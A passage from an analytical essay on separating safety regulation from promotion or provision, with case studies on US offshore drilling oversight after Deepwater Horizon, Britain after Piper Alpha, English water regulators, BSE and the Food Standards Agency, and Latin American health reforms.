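Most of the board's influence comes from publicity. By law the Transportation Department must reply to its recommendations within 90 days and publicly explain any refusal. Publicity can bring quick action when an accident is in the news. The FAA closed the dangerous part of Route 4 after the board issued urgent recommendations in 2025. Without a recent disaster, the regulator finds it easier to refuse. In 1988, after a fire in the cargo hold of an airliner near Nashville, the board asked for smoke detectors and extinguishing systems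 in similar holds. The FAA decided that they would cost too much. A ValuJet aircraft that caught fire in 1996 had neither, and the FAA made them compulsory in 1998.

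## Offshore oil and gas: one agency for leasing, revenue and safety

The United States government controls the seabed beyond a few miles from shore, so it is the oil industry's landlord there as well as its regulator. From 1982 to 2010, one agency in the Department of the Interior, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of their earnings and inspected their rigs. The department divided these jobs among three bodies after the Deepwater Horizon disaster in April 2010, then recombined leasing and safety in July 2026. Britain moved offshore safety out of its energy department in 1991, after a fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform, and soon afterwards changed what it required of oil companies.

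### Landlord, cashier and inspector

An oil company in American federal waters bids for a lease, pays rent on it and then owes a royalty, a percentage of the value of what it produces. In the years before the disaster, MMS collected an average of about $13 billion a year from offshore and onshore leases.

According to *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*, Interior created the agency in 1982 after a commission found that the US Geological Survey, a scientific agency, could not manage royalty collection effectively. Brian told Congress that royalties had been a "buried mission" there. To fix this, Interior combined royalty collection and offshore leasing in the new agency, which also became responsible for inspecting rigs.

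MMS had about 1,700 employees in 2010, but very few were inspectors. The Outer Continental Shelf Safety Oversight Board's *Report to Secretary of the Interior Ken Salazar* (2010), by three senior Interior officials, counted 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico and five for 23 facilities in the Pacific region. Consultants had warned in 2007 that the agency's staff had shrunk by 36 per cent since 1983, while offshore oil production had risen by 185 per cent since 1982.

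Inspectors had no standard training or certification, and some relied on company employees to explain the equipment they were inspecting. The maximum fine was $35,000 per violation per day, at facilities that often cost between $500,000 and $1 million a day to run. In 2009 MMS recorded 2,298 violations, considered fines for only 87 of them and collected $919,000. Inspectors' strongest penalty was an order to stop work, which could cost a company far more than a fine. They shut down whole facilities in the Gulf 121 times that year.

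Most of the inspectors the Outer Continental Shelf Safety Oversight Board interviewed said that companies pressed them to report fewer violations. One inspector arrived at a platform to find that the operator had flown in the inspector's brother to act as compliance officer, and the inspector refused to work with him there. When some companies disliked a district office's answer on a permit, they called other offices until an engineer said yes. A separate safety agency would still have drawn its inspectors from the same Gulf communities.

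### How the presidential commission explained the blowout

On 20 April 2010 gas and oil burst out of BP's Macondo well and set fire to Deepwater Horizon, the rig that was drilling it. Eleven people died, and almost five million barrels of oil leaked into the Gulf of Mexico. President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to investigate. It traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP, by Transocean, which owned the rig, and by Halliburton, which had supplied the cement meant to seal the bottom of the well.

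A pressure test showed that the cement had failed, but the crew misread the result and kept removing the heavy drilling mud that was holding down the oil and gas. *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly* (2011), given to Congress by the commission's co-chairs, states that no federal regulation specified how to carry out this test or what counted as passing it. MMS had also approved BP's plan to set another cement plug unusually deep, one of nine decisions that the commission listed as having raised the risk.

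The National Commission linked these gaps to the agency's mixed mission. A 1978 law called for the "expeditious and orderly development" of offshore oil, while MMS also had to protect workers and the environment. The commission found that politicians who wanted lease revenue and companies that wanted quick permits pushed the agency towards development, and that nobody had given it clear guidance on how to balance development with protection. The commissioners wrote that MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from its creation (quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*). The multitask model would predict much the same.

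The commission's best evidence was what happened to two proposed rules. Under several presidents, MMS tried to require companies to manage all their hazards, including those their contractors created, under one documented system. The industry objected, and the agency did not adopt the rule until September 2010. MMS also proposed requiring companies to report more accidents and near misses, but dropped the idea after the White House budget office accepted the industry's complaints about cost.

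These cases show weak oversight, but they only partly fit the commission's explanation. MMS itself proposed both rules, and a separate safety agency would have faced the same industry opposition and needed approval from the same budget office. Congress and the White House also set MMS's budget, and the part for offshore work stayed flat or fell over two decades in which deepwater production grew enormously.

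### The split of 2010 and 2011

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the break-up of MMS on 19 May 2010, before the commission reported. The Regulatory Review quotes him as saying that the agency had "three distinct and conflicting missions". Interior carried out the order in stages.

| Period | Leasing | Safety | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 to June 2010 | MMS | MMS | MMS |
| October 2010 to September 2011 | Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement | The same bureau | Office of Natural Resources Revenue |
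| October 2011 to July 2026 | Bureau of Ocean Energy Management | Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement | Office of Natural Resources Revenue |
| From July 2026 | Marine Minerals Administration | Marine Minerals Administration | Office of Natural Resources Revenue |

Leasing and safety were in separate bureaus, but both answered to the same assistant secretary. The National Commission thought this left safety too exposed to pressure for production and revenue. It wanted an independent safety agency inside Interior, with its own statute, income from industry fees, and a technically qualified director appointed by the president for five or six years. Graham and Reilly warned that only Congress could properly secure a fixed term that outlasted a presidency. Congress never created the agency, so a later secretary could undo the split with another order.

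### Carrigan's challenge

The most thorough criticism of this diagnosis is *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2017), which questions the belief that competing missions caused the regulatory failures behind the American housing crash, the Gulf spill and Fukushima. Carrigan, a political scientist, uses a statistical comparison of agencies, a history of MMS and a theoretical analysis.

In his statistical analysis, Carrigan compared agencies that only regulated with regulators that had other jobs as well. He used scores from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, a questionnaire that the White House budget office applied to about a thousand federal programmes between 2002 and 2008. It covered each programme's purpose, planning, management and results, with results counting for half the score. On average, the regulators with other jobs scored lower.

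That result seems to support the critics of MMS, but it does not establish that splitting an agency would improve it. Legislatures may be more likely to combine jobs in areas where voters want conflicting things, such as cheap fuel and clean beaches, and a regulator in such an area would struggle under any structure. The scores also measured officials' judgements of how well a programme was run, not the number of accidents it prevented.

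Carrigan finds that MMS's missions were less entangled than Salazar's description suggests. The revenue staff worked mainly near Denver under their own managers, and the people who oversaw drilling worked mainly in the Gulf region. Associated Press' *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies* (2026) describes a 2008 report by Interior's inspector general on the agency's most notorious scandal, in which employees took gifts from energy companies and had sex with the companies' staff. The report mainly concerned a royalty programme in Colorado, although many people cited it in 2010 as proof that the rig inspectors were corrupt.

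Carrigan puts more weight on what voters and politicians wanted. On Carrigan's reading, MMS favoured production because elected governments wanted it to. Congress had cut royalties in 1995 to encourage drilling in deep water. When petrol passed four dollars a gallon in 2008, polls showed majority support for more offshore drilling, and President Bush and Congress allowed long-standing bans on drilling off much of the coast to lapse. Three weeks before the blowout, Obama proposed opening new areas. Few people in either party were asking for stricter inspections, partly because offshore wells had caused no comparable American spill for forty years. Carrigan's later chapter, *Reform in Real Time*, similarly connects the decision to break up MMS with public and political attitudes after the spill.

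He argues on theoretical grounds that the best structure depends partly on how much two jobs need coordinating. An official who decides which parts of the seabed to lease should know whether anyone can drill there safely, and inspectors benefit from knowing the geology that the leasing staff have studied. If separate bodies share this knowledge badly, splitting the agency can make regulation worse even though its missions conflict.

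Carrigan's account is convincing about royalties but weaker about leasing. MMS already kept revenue in its own division, but the other division handled leasing, permits and inspections, and the National Commission saw the main conflict between development and safety there. Public demand for more oil also doesn't explain why 55 people inspected 3,000 facilities. If voters who wanted drilling had known how little of it was inspected, they could also have wanted proper inspections.

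### What happened after the split

If the commission was right, separating safety from leasing should have produced a regulator that enforced rules more firmly and continued to after the public lost interest. The improvement would be only partial, because Congress had not given the safety bureau a fixed-term director or a protected income. Carrigan's account suggests that the rules, whichever body wrote them, would tighten soon after the disaster and loosen when politicians again wanted production. It also suggests that old weaknesses in staffing and expertise would survive the reorganisation.

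The timing of the rules fits Carrigan's account better. The first major reforms, on well design and companies' safety management, came out in the autumn of 2010, when one bureau still handled both leasing and safety. The separate safety bureau issued stricter rules on controlling wells in 2016, relaxed them in 2019 under President Trump and restored some of them in 2023 under President Biden, though its structure hardly changed in those years.

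Audits by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) support the same conclusion. In July 2012 GAO reported that Interior had finished the reorganisation and adopted rules to reduce the risk of a blowout, but still struggled to hire enough qualified people. In February 2016 it found that the safety bureau was relying on pre-disaster investigation procedures, and that the bureau's latest internal restructuring had not fixed old weaknesses in investigation and enforcement. A year later GAO blamed a lack of commitment from the bureau's leaders and described distrust between headquarters and field staff.

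Companies must plug wells and remove platforms when they stop using them, since abandoned structures can leak or collapse in storms. The GAO's January 2024 audit found that more than 2,700 wells and 500 platforms in the Gulf were overdue for this work in June 2023, and that the safety bureau had rarely used its powers to enforce the deadlines. Although the bureau did not sell leases, it was still reluctant to act against companies, some of which might have gone bankrupt and left others to pay for the work.

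The audits cannot show how a combined agency would have performed over the same years, but they are evidence that removing the promotional role is not enough to create a strong regulator. The commission never claimed it would be enough, and nobody has tested the more independent agency it proposed.

### Britain after Piper Alpha

On the evening of 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, a platform in the British North Sea, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and fires then burst pipelines carrying gas from neighbouring platforms. The disaster killed 167 people.

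The Department of Energy regulated offshore safety and was also responsible for getting oil out of the North Sea. One of its inspectors visited Piper Alpha less than two weeks before the platform exploded. He was following up a worker's death in 1987 that, like the explosion, involved the platform's system of work permits, and he concluded that the company seemed to have learned its lesson. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, found such inspections too superficial to test how well a company managed safety.

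In November 1990 Cullen recommended moving offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's general regulator of workplace safety. Trade unions had argued for this since 1980 because they thought a department interested in production should not police it. Cullen considered that argument, but competence was at least as important to his recommendation. The Executive already regulated dangerous chemical plants on land the way he wanted platforms regulated, and it had more specialists. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations, and the Executive took over offshore safety in April 1991.

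Cullen's other main reform was the safety case, a documented argument by the operator that its installation is safe enough to run. Earlier British rules had specified what equipment companies must install. A company could follow every rule and still overlook how a fire in one part of a platform might spread to another. Regulations introduced the new system in 1992.

1. The operator identifies every hazard that could cause a major accident, such as a blowout, a gas fire or a collision with a ship, and estimates how likely each is and how many people it could kill.
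2. It describes its precautions and shows that they reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.
3. It explains how its managers will keep those precautions working, including when contractors do the job.
4. The regulator's specialists examine the argument and accept or reject it. Running an installation without an accepted safety case is a crime.
5. Inspectors check that the operator does what it promised. The operator must revise the case before any major change and review it at least every five years.

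"Reasonably practicable" is a stricter test than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose a blast wall costs £600,000 and, for 25 years, cuts the yearly chance of a fire that would kill 40 people from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20,000. It would save 0.15 lives on average (40 × 0.00015 × 25). At £2 million per life, the benefit is £300,000, half the cost. The operator would normally still have to build the wall, because under British law it may leave the wall out only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

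Under a safety case, the people who know the installation best are responsible for finding its hazards. They also choose their own assumptions, so the regulator needs experts who can tell a sound argument from a well-presented one. A British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that its safety case was full of errors, and that those who prepared and approved it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

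### Why the effects are hard to tell apart

Reported serious oil and gas leaks on British platforms fell over the two decades after Piper Alpha, but the decline had several possible causes. Britain changed its regulator and its method of regulation within about two years of each other. Companies had begun fitting emergency valves to their pipelines before either reform, and the deaths of 167 colleagues had frightened people across the industry. Comparing British accident figures from before and after cannot separate the effects of these changes.

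It was practical to make the two reforms together because a safety case needs a regulator with the skill to assess it and the authority to reject it, and Cullen doubted that the Department of Energy was the right body. Disasters also create short periods in which governments can pass several reforms at once. The cases that attract the most attention are therefore usually the hardest to learn from, because the effects of each reform are difficult to separate.

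Norway changed how it regulated offshore safety long before it created a separate safety agency. After a floating accommodation platform capsized in 1980 and killed 123 people, it made companies responsible for showing that they controlled their own risks. One directorate handled both safety and the management of oil resources, reporting to a different ministry on each, until the government created a separate safety authority in 2004. A regulator can therefore hold companies responsible in this way for about two decades without full structural separation. Norway also had strong unions and a large state oil company, which makes its experience harder to apply elsewhere.

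The United States, by contrast, split up its agency and adopted only part of the British method. The National Commission recommended something like the safety case for very deep wells and other high-risk areas. Interior instead required companies to have a safety management system and commission audits of it, but they did not need the regulator to accept a full safety case before they drilled. Interior also rewrote its technical rules and hired more inspectors, so the American figures are no easier to interpret than the British ones.

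### The merger of 2026

The Trump administration announced on 3 April 2026 that it would reunite the leasing and safety bureaus. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order on 10 July, creating the Marine Minerals Administration with immediate effect. *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* (Schuler, 2026) reports that Interior was still extending the separation in 2023, by moving safety oversight of offshore wind farms from the leasing bureau to the safety bureau.

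The stated reason was efficiency. In the Department of the Interior order *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, Burgum argued that two bureaus with overlapping work and offices in the same cities did not need separate executives, computer systems and support staff. He said the merger would make better use of experts, improve safety and advance the administration's "energy dominance" agenda. All existing safety rules remained in force, and the revenue office stayed separate. The offshore industry's trade association told the Associated Press that two agencies administering the same law had caused inconsistencies and delays.

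Critics replied that Interior was reversing a central reform of the Deepwater Horizon period. Stevenson (2026) reports in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that people who had investigated the old regulatory system warned of problems for safety and environmental oversight. Democrats in Congress asked the GAO in July to examine the merger, including whether Interior had set measurable goals for it.

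Burgum's order responds to the concern about conflicting missions by treating the conflict as one between regulating drilling and collecting revenue, which the separate revenue office resolves. That separation mattered least, since revenue already had its own division inside MMS, and the order removes the separation between leasing and safety. The order also states that reviews of the disaster blamed companies' operational failures and not the organisation of MMS. That is accurate about the immediate causes, but the National Commission also called for fundamental reform of how the government organised its oversight.

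Carrigan's work gives the merger somewhat better support, because it suggests that coordinating leasing and safety is valuable and that the split achieved less than its supporters hoped. But if political demand for production is the main danger, 2026 was an awkward time to merge the agencies, because a 2025 law requires 30 lease sales in the Gulf and six in Alaska's Cook Inlet over the coming decades. One director is now responsible both for holding those sales and for stopping unsafe work on the leases.

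Matt Giacona, the first person to hold that job, did so in an acting capacity and soon left. Patteson (2026), in *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*, reported on 27 August that he would leave at the start of September for Halliburton, one of the three companies the commission had blamed for the blowout. In a combined agency, a head who may later take a job in the industry oversees both the leases and the inspectors. Heads of separate agencies take such jobs too, and Giacona's move is not evidence that he favoured Halliburton in office.

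Much depends on the new agency's internal structure. A protected reporting line for inspectors, for example, would preserve some functional separation. The Department of the Interior gave the agency's director until April 2027 to settle the final structure, including "clear internal lines of authority" for enforcing safety and environmental rules, and until July 2027 to report on improvements to inspection. By 19 November 2026, before either deadline, the agency had completed its first sale of a lease area for mining the American seabed, according to The Maritime Executive's *Trump Administration Auctions Deep Sea Mining Areas at 20 Cents Per Acre* (2026).

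## Water, food and health care: sanitary regulation apart from provision

The British government plans to merge the regulators of England's water industry. Unlike the American offshore merger, this one would combine only regulators and leave the water companies outside. Sanitary regulation protects people from contaminated water, diseased meat and unsafe medicines. In water, food and health care, the question is whether the body that does this should also supply the water, support the farmers or run the hospitals. From the 1980s many governments separated sanitary regulation from provision, partly under the influence of the public-service doctrine that Britain and New Zealand were applying in other sectors.

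### Water authorities that policed themselves

From 1974 to 1989, ten regional authorities ran most of the water system in England and Wales. Each covered one or more river basins, where it supplied most of the drinking water, treated the sewage and set limits on what factories could discharge into rivers. Its own sewage works discharged into the same rivers and were among the largest polluters it had to regulate.

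This design made sense because an authority in charge of a whole river could choose between cleaning up a sewage works upstream and building a better treatment works downstream, without negotiating with anyone. In the terms of the multitask model, doing one job made the other easier. But the jobs also competed for money, which the government restricted severely from the late 1970s. By the mid-1980s about a fifth of the authorities' sewage works were breaking their discharge limits, and an authority had little reason to prosecute itself.

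In July 1988 a delivery driver tipped 20 tonnes of aluminium sulphate into the wrong tank at a treatment works near Camelford, in Cornwall, and the water went to about 20,000 people. The regional authority told customers that it was safe to drink and took more than two weeks to explain publicly what had happened. A separate inspectorate would have had less reason to keep quiet than the authority did, although it could not have stopped the driver.

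By then the government was preparing to sell the authorities. In 1986 it had proposed to sell them whole, including their powers over pollution. Conservationists obtained legal advice that European law required a public body to hold those powers, and manufacturers disliked the idea of one private company policing another. Ministers changed the plan in 1987, and the Water Act 1989 divided the authorities' work. The table also shows what the government now proposes for England.

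| Job | 1974 to 1989 | After the 1989 reforms | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying water and treating sewage | Mostly regional authorities | Private companies | Private companies |
| Controlling the companies' pollution | Regional authorities | National Rivers Authority, then the Environment Agency from 1996 | Single water regulator |
| Checking drinking water | Regional authorities and local councils | Drinking Water Inspectorate | Single water regulator |
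| Limiting prices | Regional authorities, under ministers | Ofwat | Single water regulator |

### Drinking water and rivers since 1989

Water companies still take and test most drinking-water samples. The Drinking Water Inspectorate audits this work, investigates failures and can order improvements. In the early 1990s between 1 and 2 per cent of tests failed a legal limit. By the early 2000s the share was nearer 0.1 per cent, and in recent years it has been a few hundredths of 1 per cent. Serious failures still happen. In May 2024 a parasite in the supply around Brixham, in Devon, made more than a hundred people ill.

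The improvement was not due to the new inspectorate alone, because the companies also raised bills and spent heavily to meet European limits. Scotland kept its water service in public ownership but gave it separate regulators for drinking water, pollution and prices. About 99.9 per cent of Scottish tests now also meet the standards, so private ownership was evidently not needed to achieve this.

The record on pollution is mixed. *Reforming the water sector* (2026), by the House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee, reports that bathing water has become cleaner since privatisation and that companies' compliance with a range of the Environment Agency's criteria improved between 2011 and 2024. But companies caused 75 serious pollution incidents in 2024, up from 47 the year before. According to *DEFRA Secretary should resign if Govt fails to deliver the Water Bill*, a press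 release from the Liberal Democrats, an opposition party, the agency's ratings for 2025 gave the nine large companies a combined 16 stars out of 36, the lowest total since the ratings began in 2011. The agency has tightened its criteria over the years, so the totals are hard to compare.

Severn Trent received four stars in the same ratings, while Southern, South West, Thames and Yorkshire received one each. All five companies have the same regulators, so the way the government divided regulation cannot explain the whole difference.

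The Environment Agency also depended on evidence from the companies. From about 2010 it let them take the official samples of their own treated sewage. At Southern Water, staff arranged for some works to release nothing on sampling days, so that no sample could fail. In 2019 Ofwat imposed a £126 million package on the company, mostly rebates to customers, and in 2021 a court fined it £90 million for illegal discharges. Over the 2010s the government more than halved the agency's grant for environmental protection, which left the agency less able to check the companies' evidence.

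Companies test drinking water themselves too, so self-testing alone does not explain why rivers did worse. Customers notice some faults in tap water the same day, but few people see a sewage overflow at night. Until the late 2010s most overflows had no monitor, so regulators often did not know when one was releasing sewage. Separate regulators achieved more where they could measure the results.

### Merging the water regulators

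Public anger over sewage and bills led the government to set up the Independent Water Commission under Sir Jon Cunliffe. Its final report of July 2025 made 88 recommendations, including a single water regulator for England and another for Wales. The English regulator would take over all the work of Ofwat and the Drinking Water Inspectorate, along with the water functions of the Environment Agency and of Natural England, which looks after protected sites.

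The main argument for a single regulator is that separate regulators make conflicting demands on companies. In a statement published by the UK Parliament in July 2025, a minister blamed the fragmented system for "contradictory and competing priorities". If the Environment Agency tells a company to remove more phosphorus from its sewage, but Ofwat will not let bills rise enough to pay for the equipment, the company can blame Ofwat for the pollution and the Environment Agency for the cost. A single regulator would have to decide both how much phosphorus the company must remove and how much bills can rise, and would be accountable for the result.

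The government accepted the proposal in a white paper on 20 January 2026. Mondaq's *Water Sector Reforms* describes dedicated supervisory teams for each company, earlier intervention when performance slips, and a new power to fine companies directly for breaking drinking-water rules. The regulator would also have a chief engineer and check infrastructure itself, so that firms "are not marking their own homework" (The Independent, *Water companies face biggest overhaul in a generation as new regulator unveiled*, 2026). This part of the plan addresses what happened at Southern Water more directly than the merger does.

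A merger could damage the Drinking Water Inspectorate, the part of the system that works. The Water Report's *The Independent Water Commission* (2025) notes that the commission acknowledged the inspectorate's effective performance, in contrast to the other three regulators. The inspectorate has one clear mission, which in Tirole's theory helps officials build a reputation. Inside a larger body, its staff would compete for money and attention with people working on prices and sewage. As in the French nuclear merger, outsiders would also find it harder to see disputes, in this case over whether to put low bills or clean rivers first.

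MPs on the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee support the merger only tentatively. They worry that a team working closely with one company will come to share its view, and their *Water sector reform must close loopholes on pollution reporting* (2026) warns of a "revolving door" between the regulator and the companies. They want strict recruitment rules, audits by the environment department, independent analysis from regional water authorities, and full oversight of the appointment of the regulator's chair and chief executive. They also point out that a regulator built around water companies fits poorly with a plan to tackle all sources of water pollution together.

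The merger carries a risk of capture, poor coordination and hidden compromises, but it would not by itself recreate the authorities of 1974, which judged their own operations. The companies would still need permits from a public body that owns no sewage works and earns nothing from selling water.

A separate proposal would let the government buy more shares in the large English water companies. The environment department's *Pathway to stronger public control of the water industry revealed* (September 2026) says the Water Bill will remove limits of between 1 and 3 per cent on government shareholdings. If ministers bought large stakes, they would own part of the companies while also choosing who leads the regulator. The Australian states that owned electricity networks had a similar conflict of interest.

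Both changes need legislation. The government had promised the bill for 2026 but had not published it by 2 December that year, so the four regulators remained separate. The committee wants a new regulatory framework in place by 2030.

### What the BSE inquiry found

In food, the conflict was between protecting consumers and supporting producers. Britain's Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (MAFF) promoted farming and the food industry and was also responsible for much of food safety. In November 1986 its veterinary laboratory identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease that cattle caught from feed containing the remains of infected animals. For years ministers assured the public that beef was safe. In March 1996 they announced that people had probably caught a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease from BSE, and this new form has killed 178 people in Britain.

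A public inquiry led by Lord Phillips, a senior judge, reported in October 2000. It concluded that MAFF had no policy of favouring producers at consumers' expense, though many people had expected the opposite finding. It also found that the government had not lied, and that ministers and officials sincerely believed the risk to people was remote. It judged most of their protective measures sensible, but criticised delays and weak enforcement, and called the campaign to reassure the public a mistake.

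Some of the failures do look like the result of giving one ministry two jobs. In the first half of 1987 MAFF restricted information about the disease, partly because it feared harm to exports. It did not ask the Department of Health for advice until March 1988, about 16 months after identifying the disease. When it banned the suspect cattle feed that summer, it gave the feed trade about five weeks to clear its stocks, and some merchants and farmers kept using them after that.

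Other failures had little to do with promoting farming. Officials did not realise that a peppercorn-sized amount of infected tissue could infect a cow, so they underestimated the danger of traces of pig and poultry feed getting into cattle feed at the mills. Tens of thousands of cattle born after the feed ban developed the disease. In November 1989 the government also banned the riskiest cattle organs from human food. Local councils enforced this ban in slaughterhouses and had no duty to promote farming, yet government vets who made unannounced visits in 1995 found faults at nearly half the plants.

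The Department of Health had no farmers to support, yet its chief medical officer also told the public that beef was safe to eat. Both departments relied on a working party of outside scientists, which in 1989 had judged the risk to people remote. A separate food agency given the same advice would probably have made the same first mistake, though it might have asked for advice sooner and been more open about the doubts.

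The inquiry examined whether MAFF deliberately favoured producers, so its conclusion doesn't fully clear the ministry's structure. In the multitask model, a ministry can neglect one of its tasks without intending to favour anyone. Once people knew that the ministry also represented farmers, they had reason to doubt its reassurances even when those were correct.

### The Food Standards Agency

The government had already decided to separate the jobs before Phillips reported. Material from the University of Reading traces the proposal from a report by the nutritionist Philip James in May 1997 to a white paper in January 1998 and a draft bill a year later. Public trust was part of the purpose from the beginning. According to the Health Foundation's *Food Standards Agency*, the white paper was meant to show the public that "overlaps, conflicting objectives or incoherence" did not undermine food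 controls.

The Food Standards Agency opened on 1 April 2000 as a government department without a minister at its head, though health ministers answer for it in Parliament. It took over responsibility for food safety and standards from MAFF and the Department of Health. It also took over the Meat Hygiene Service, which inspects slaughterhouses, according to The National Archives' *Food Standards Agency*. Its main legal objectives are to protect public health from risks in food and to protect consumers' other interests in food, according to the agency's *The FSA Brochure*. It can publish its advice to ministers, so they cannot keep a warning secret.

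MAFF remained responsible for controlling animal disease on farms and approving pesticides and veterinary medicines until 2001, when the government abolished it and gave most of its work to the new environment department. A disease like BSE, which begins in cattle and reaches people through food, therefore still involves at least two departments.

In 2010 ministers divided the work further, moving nutrition policy in England to the health department and most food labelling policy to the environment department. After inspectors found horsemeat in products sold as beef in early 2013, the National Audit Office, which audits central government, reported that this division had caused confusion about who was responsible.

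Promotion has since returned to the agency in a milder form. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Letter to the chair of the Food Standards Agency* (2026), published on 8 July, confirmed "agreed economic growth goals" for it. These goals give managers a second and more easily measured result to report, but they do not amount to a dual mandate, because a letter from a minister does not change the agency's objectives in law.

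### Assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it

After BSE and a 1999 dioxin scandal in Belgium, the European Union took the scientific assessment of food risks away from the officials who write food law. A 2002 regulation created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to evaluate these risks but gave it no power to ban anything. The European Commission and the member states decide what to do about the risks, which the regulation calls risk management.

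A food colouring with invented numbers shows where the line falls.

1. Assessors find that rats suffer no harm at 100 milligrams a day per kilogram of body weight. They divide this by 100 to allow for differences between rats and people and between one person and another. The safe daily intake is therefore 1 milligram per kilogram.
2. They estimate what people eat. A child weighing 20 kilograms can safely have 20 milligrams a day. If she eats half a kilogram of food containing 60 milligrams of colouring per kilogram, she gets 30 milligrams.
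3. EFSA reports that some children exceed the safe intake by half.
4. The Commission and member states weigh this result against costs, available substitutes and what inspectors can enforce. They might cut the permitted level to 40 milligrams per kilogram, which brings the child back to 20 milligrams, or they might ban the colouring.

Because EFSA publishes its assessments, outsiders can see whether politicians have followed them. Outsiders could do the same with the assessments of France's nuclear institute before it merged with the regulator. Separating assessment from the decision also lets a politician reject a measure as too expensive without asking scientists to call a substance safer than they think it is.

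Risk assessment is harder to separate from risk management when the evidence is incomplete. In May 2021 EFSA concluded that it could no longer consider titanium dioxide, a white colouring, safe in food, because it could not rule out damage to DNA. The Commission banned it the following year. Britain's advisers looked at much the same evidence and disagreed, and the colouring stayed legal in Great Britain. The two groups differed partly over how much doubt is acceptable, which is close to the question risk managers are supposed to answer.

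EFSA also relies heavily on studies funded by the manufacturers seeking approval, so separating assessors from politicians does not protect them from industry influence. Since 2021 European law has required companies to notify EFSA of new studies before starting them, which makes it harder to hide an unwelcome result.

Britain's Food Standards Agency assesses many risks and advises on what to do about them within one organisation, using separate scientific committees. Its role is likely to shrink because of a deal on food and animal health that Britain and the EU reached on 20 November 2026 (Grylls, 2026, *Concerns raised over food safety in new UK-EU pact*). Under the deal, the UK will start to follow EU food safety rules again, according to *EU and UK agree to cut food safety controls* (Whitworth, 2026). EFSA's assessments should then matter more in Britain, including those that British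 scientists dispute.

### Dividing health systems by function in Latin America

Latin American reformers applied separation to whole health systems. The best-known proposal is a 1997 article on "structured pluralism" by Juan Luis Londoño, an economist who had been Colombia's health minister, and Julio Frenk, a doctor who later became Mexico's. They objected that most countries in the region divided care by social class. The health ministry treated the poor, social security institutes treated workers with formal jobs, and private clinics treated people who could pay. Each raised its own money and ran its own hospitals.

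Londoño and Frenk wanted to divide the system by function, so that each kind of organisation did one job for everybody.

| Function | What it involves | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Modulation | Setting policy and fair rules for the whole system | Health ministry |
| Financing | Collecting and pooling money for care | Social security institutes, extended gradually to everyone |
| Articulation | Enrolling people, organising networks of hospitals and doctors, managing quality | Competing organisations, paid a fixed sum per member that reflects health risks |
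| Delivery | Treating patients | Public and private providers |

The ministry would stop running personal health services. "Modulation" is close to what the World Health Organization, where Frenk then worked, called stewardship in 2000. Modulation covers more than safety rules, so countries also had to decide who would control medicines, medical devices and clinic premises. If a ministry closes a ward in a dirty hospital that it runs, it has to find the money and the beds, and if it buys medicines, it saves money by approving cheap ones. Colombia, Brazil and Mexico all gave medicines to specialised agencies between 1993 and 2001, though the agencies remained tied to the health ministry to varying degrees.

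Colombia went furthest in separating the functions. Londoño was minister when its congress passed Law 100 in December 1993, so the 1997 article partly generalised from a reform he had led. He described the reform in "Managing Competition in the Tropics", a chapter in the Inter-American Development Bank's *Health Services in Latin America and Asia*.

1. Workers and employers pay a share of wages into a national fund, and taxes help cover people who cannot contribute.
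2. Each person joins an insurer. The fund pays the insurer a fixed yearly sum that depends on the member's age, sex and place of residence.
3. The insurer signs contracts with public and private hospitals and clinics, which treat the patients.
4. A national institute, INVIMA, decides which medicines companies may sell, while local health authorities check that clinics meet minimum standards.
5. A separate supervisor, the National Health Superintendency, inspects insurers and providers and can fine them or take them over.

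In the early 1990s about a quarter of Colombians had health insurance, and now more than 95 per cent do. The economists Grant Miller, Diana Pinto and Marcos Vera-Hernández found that subsidised insurance protected poor families from very large medical bills and increased their use of preventive care. The government also spent much more on health, so these substantial gains cannot be attributed to separation alone.

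The separation between insurers and providers did not last in practice. Insurers bought clinics and sent their members there, so the organisation checking a clinic's bills also profited from them. In 2007 Congress barred insurers from directing more than 30 per cent of their spending to their own providers. The government took over the largest insurer, SaludCoop, in 2011 after finding that it had diverted money meant for care. By the end of April 2024 the superintendency had in effect become an operator as well as a supervisor, having taken over insurers covering roughly half the population and appointed people to run them.

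Critics doubt that the functional design was ever neutral. Global Health Watch argues that separating regulation, financing, insurance and delivery allowed private insurers to obtain public health funds. *Health System reform in Chile and Colombia* treats World Bank policy as a decisive influence and links the reforms to growing inequality in the region. Almeida, comparing reforms in several countries, found that those in Latin America were more radical than elsewhere, although they started from worse conditions and had far too little money. Laffont similarly warned that poor countries are the least able to staff separate bodies.

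A government can easily weaken a separate sanitary regulator, as happened in Mexico. Frenk's health ministry set up a federal commission in 2001 to regulate medicines, food and other health risks. The commission belonged to the ministry but had some autonomy and reported to the health secretary. In August 2020 a presidential decree kept it in the ministry but placed it under one of the secretary's deputies.

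### Separating purchasers from providers

The English National Health Service (NHS) provides the most evidence on separating paying for care from delivering it. Before 1991, local health authorities both received the money and managed the hospitals. From 1991, the authorities and some family doctors bought care, and hospitals became semi-independent trusts that sold it. A purchaser that ran no hospitals was supposed to demand better care and take its money elsewhere if a hospital did not provide it.

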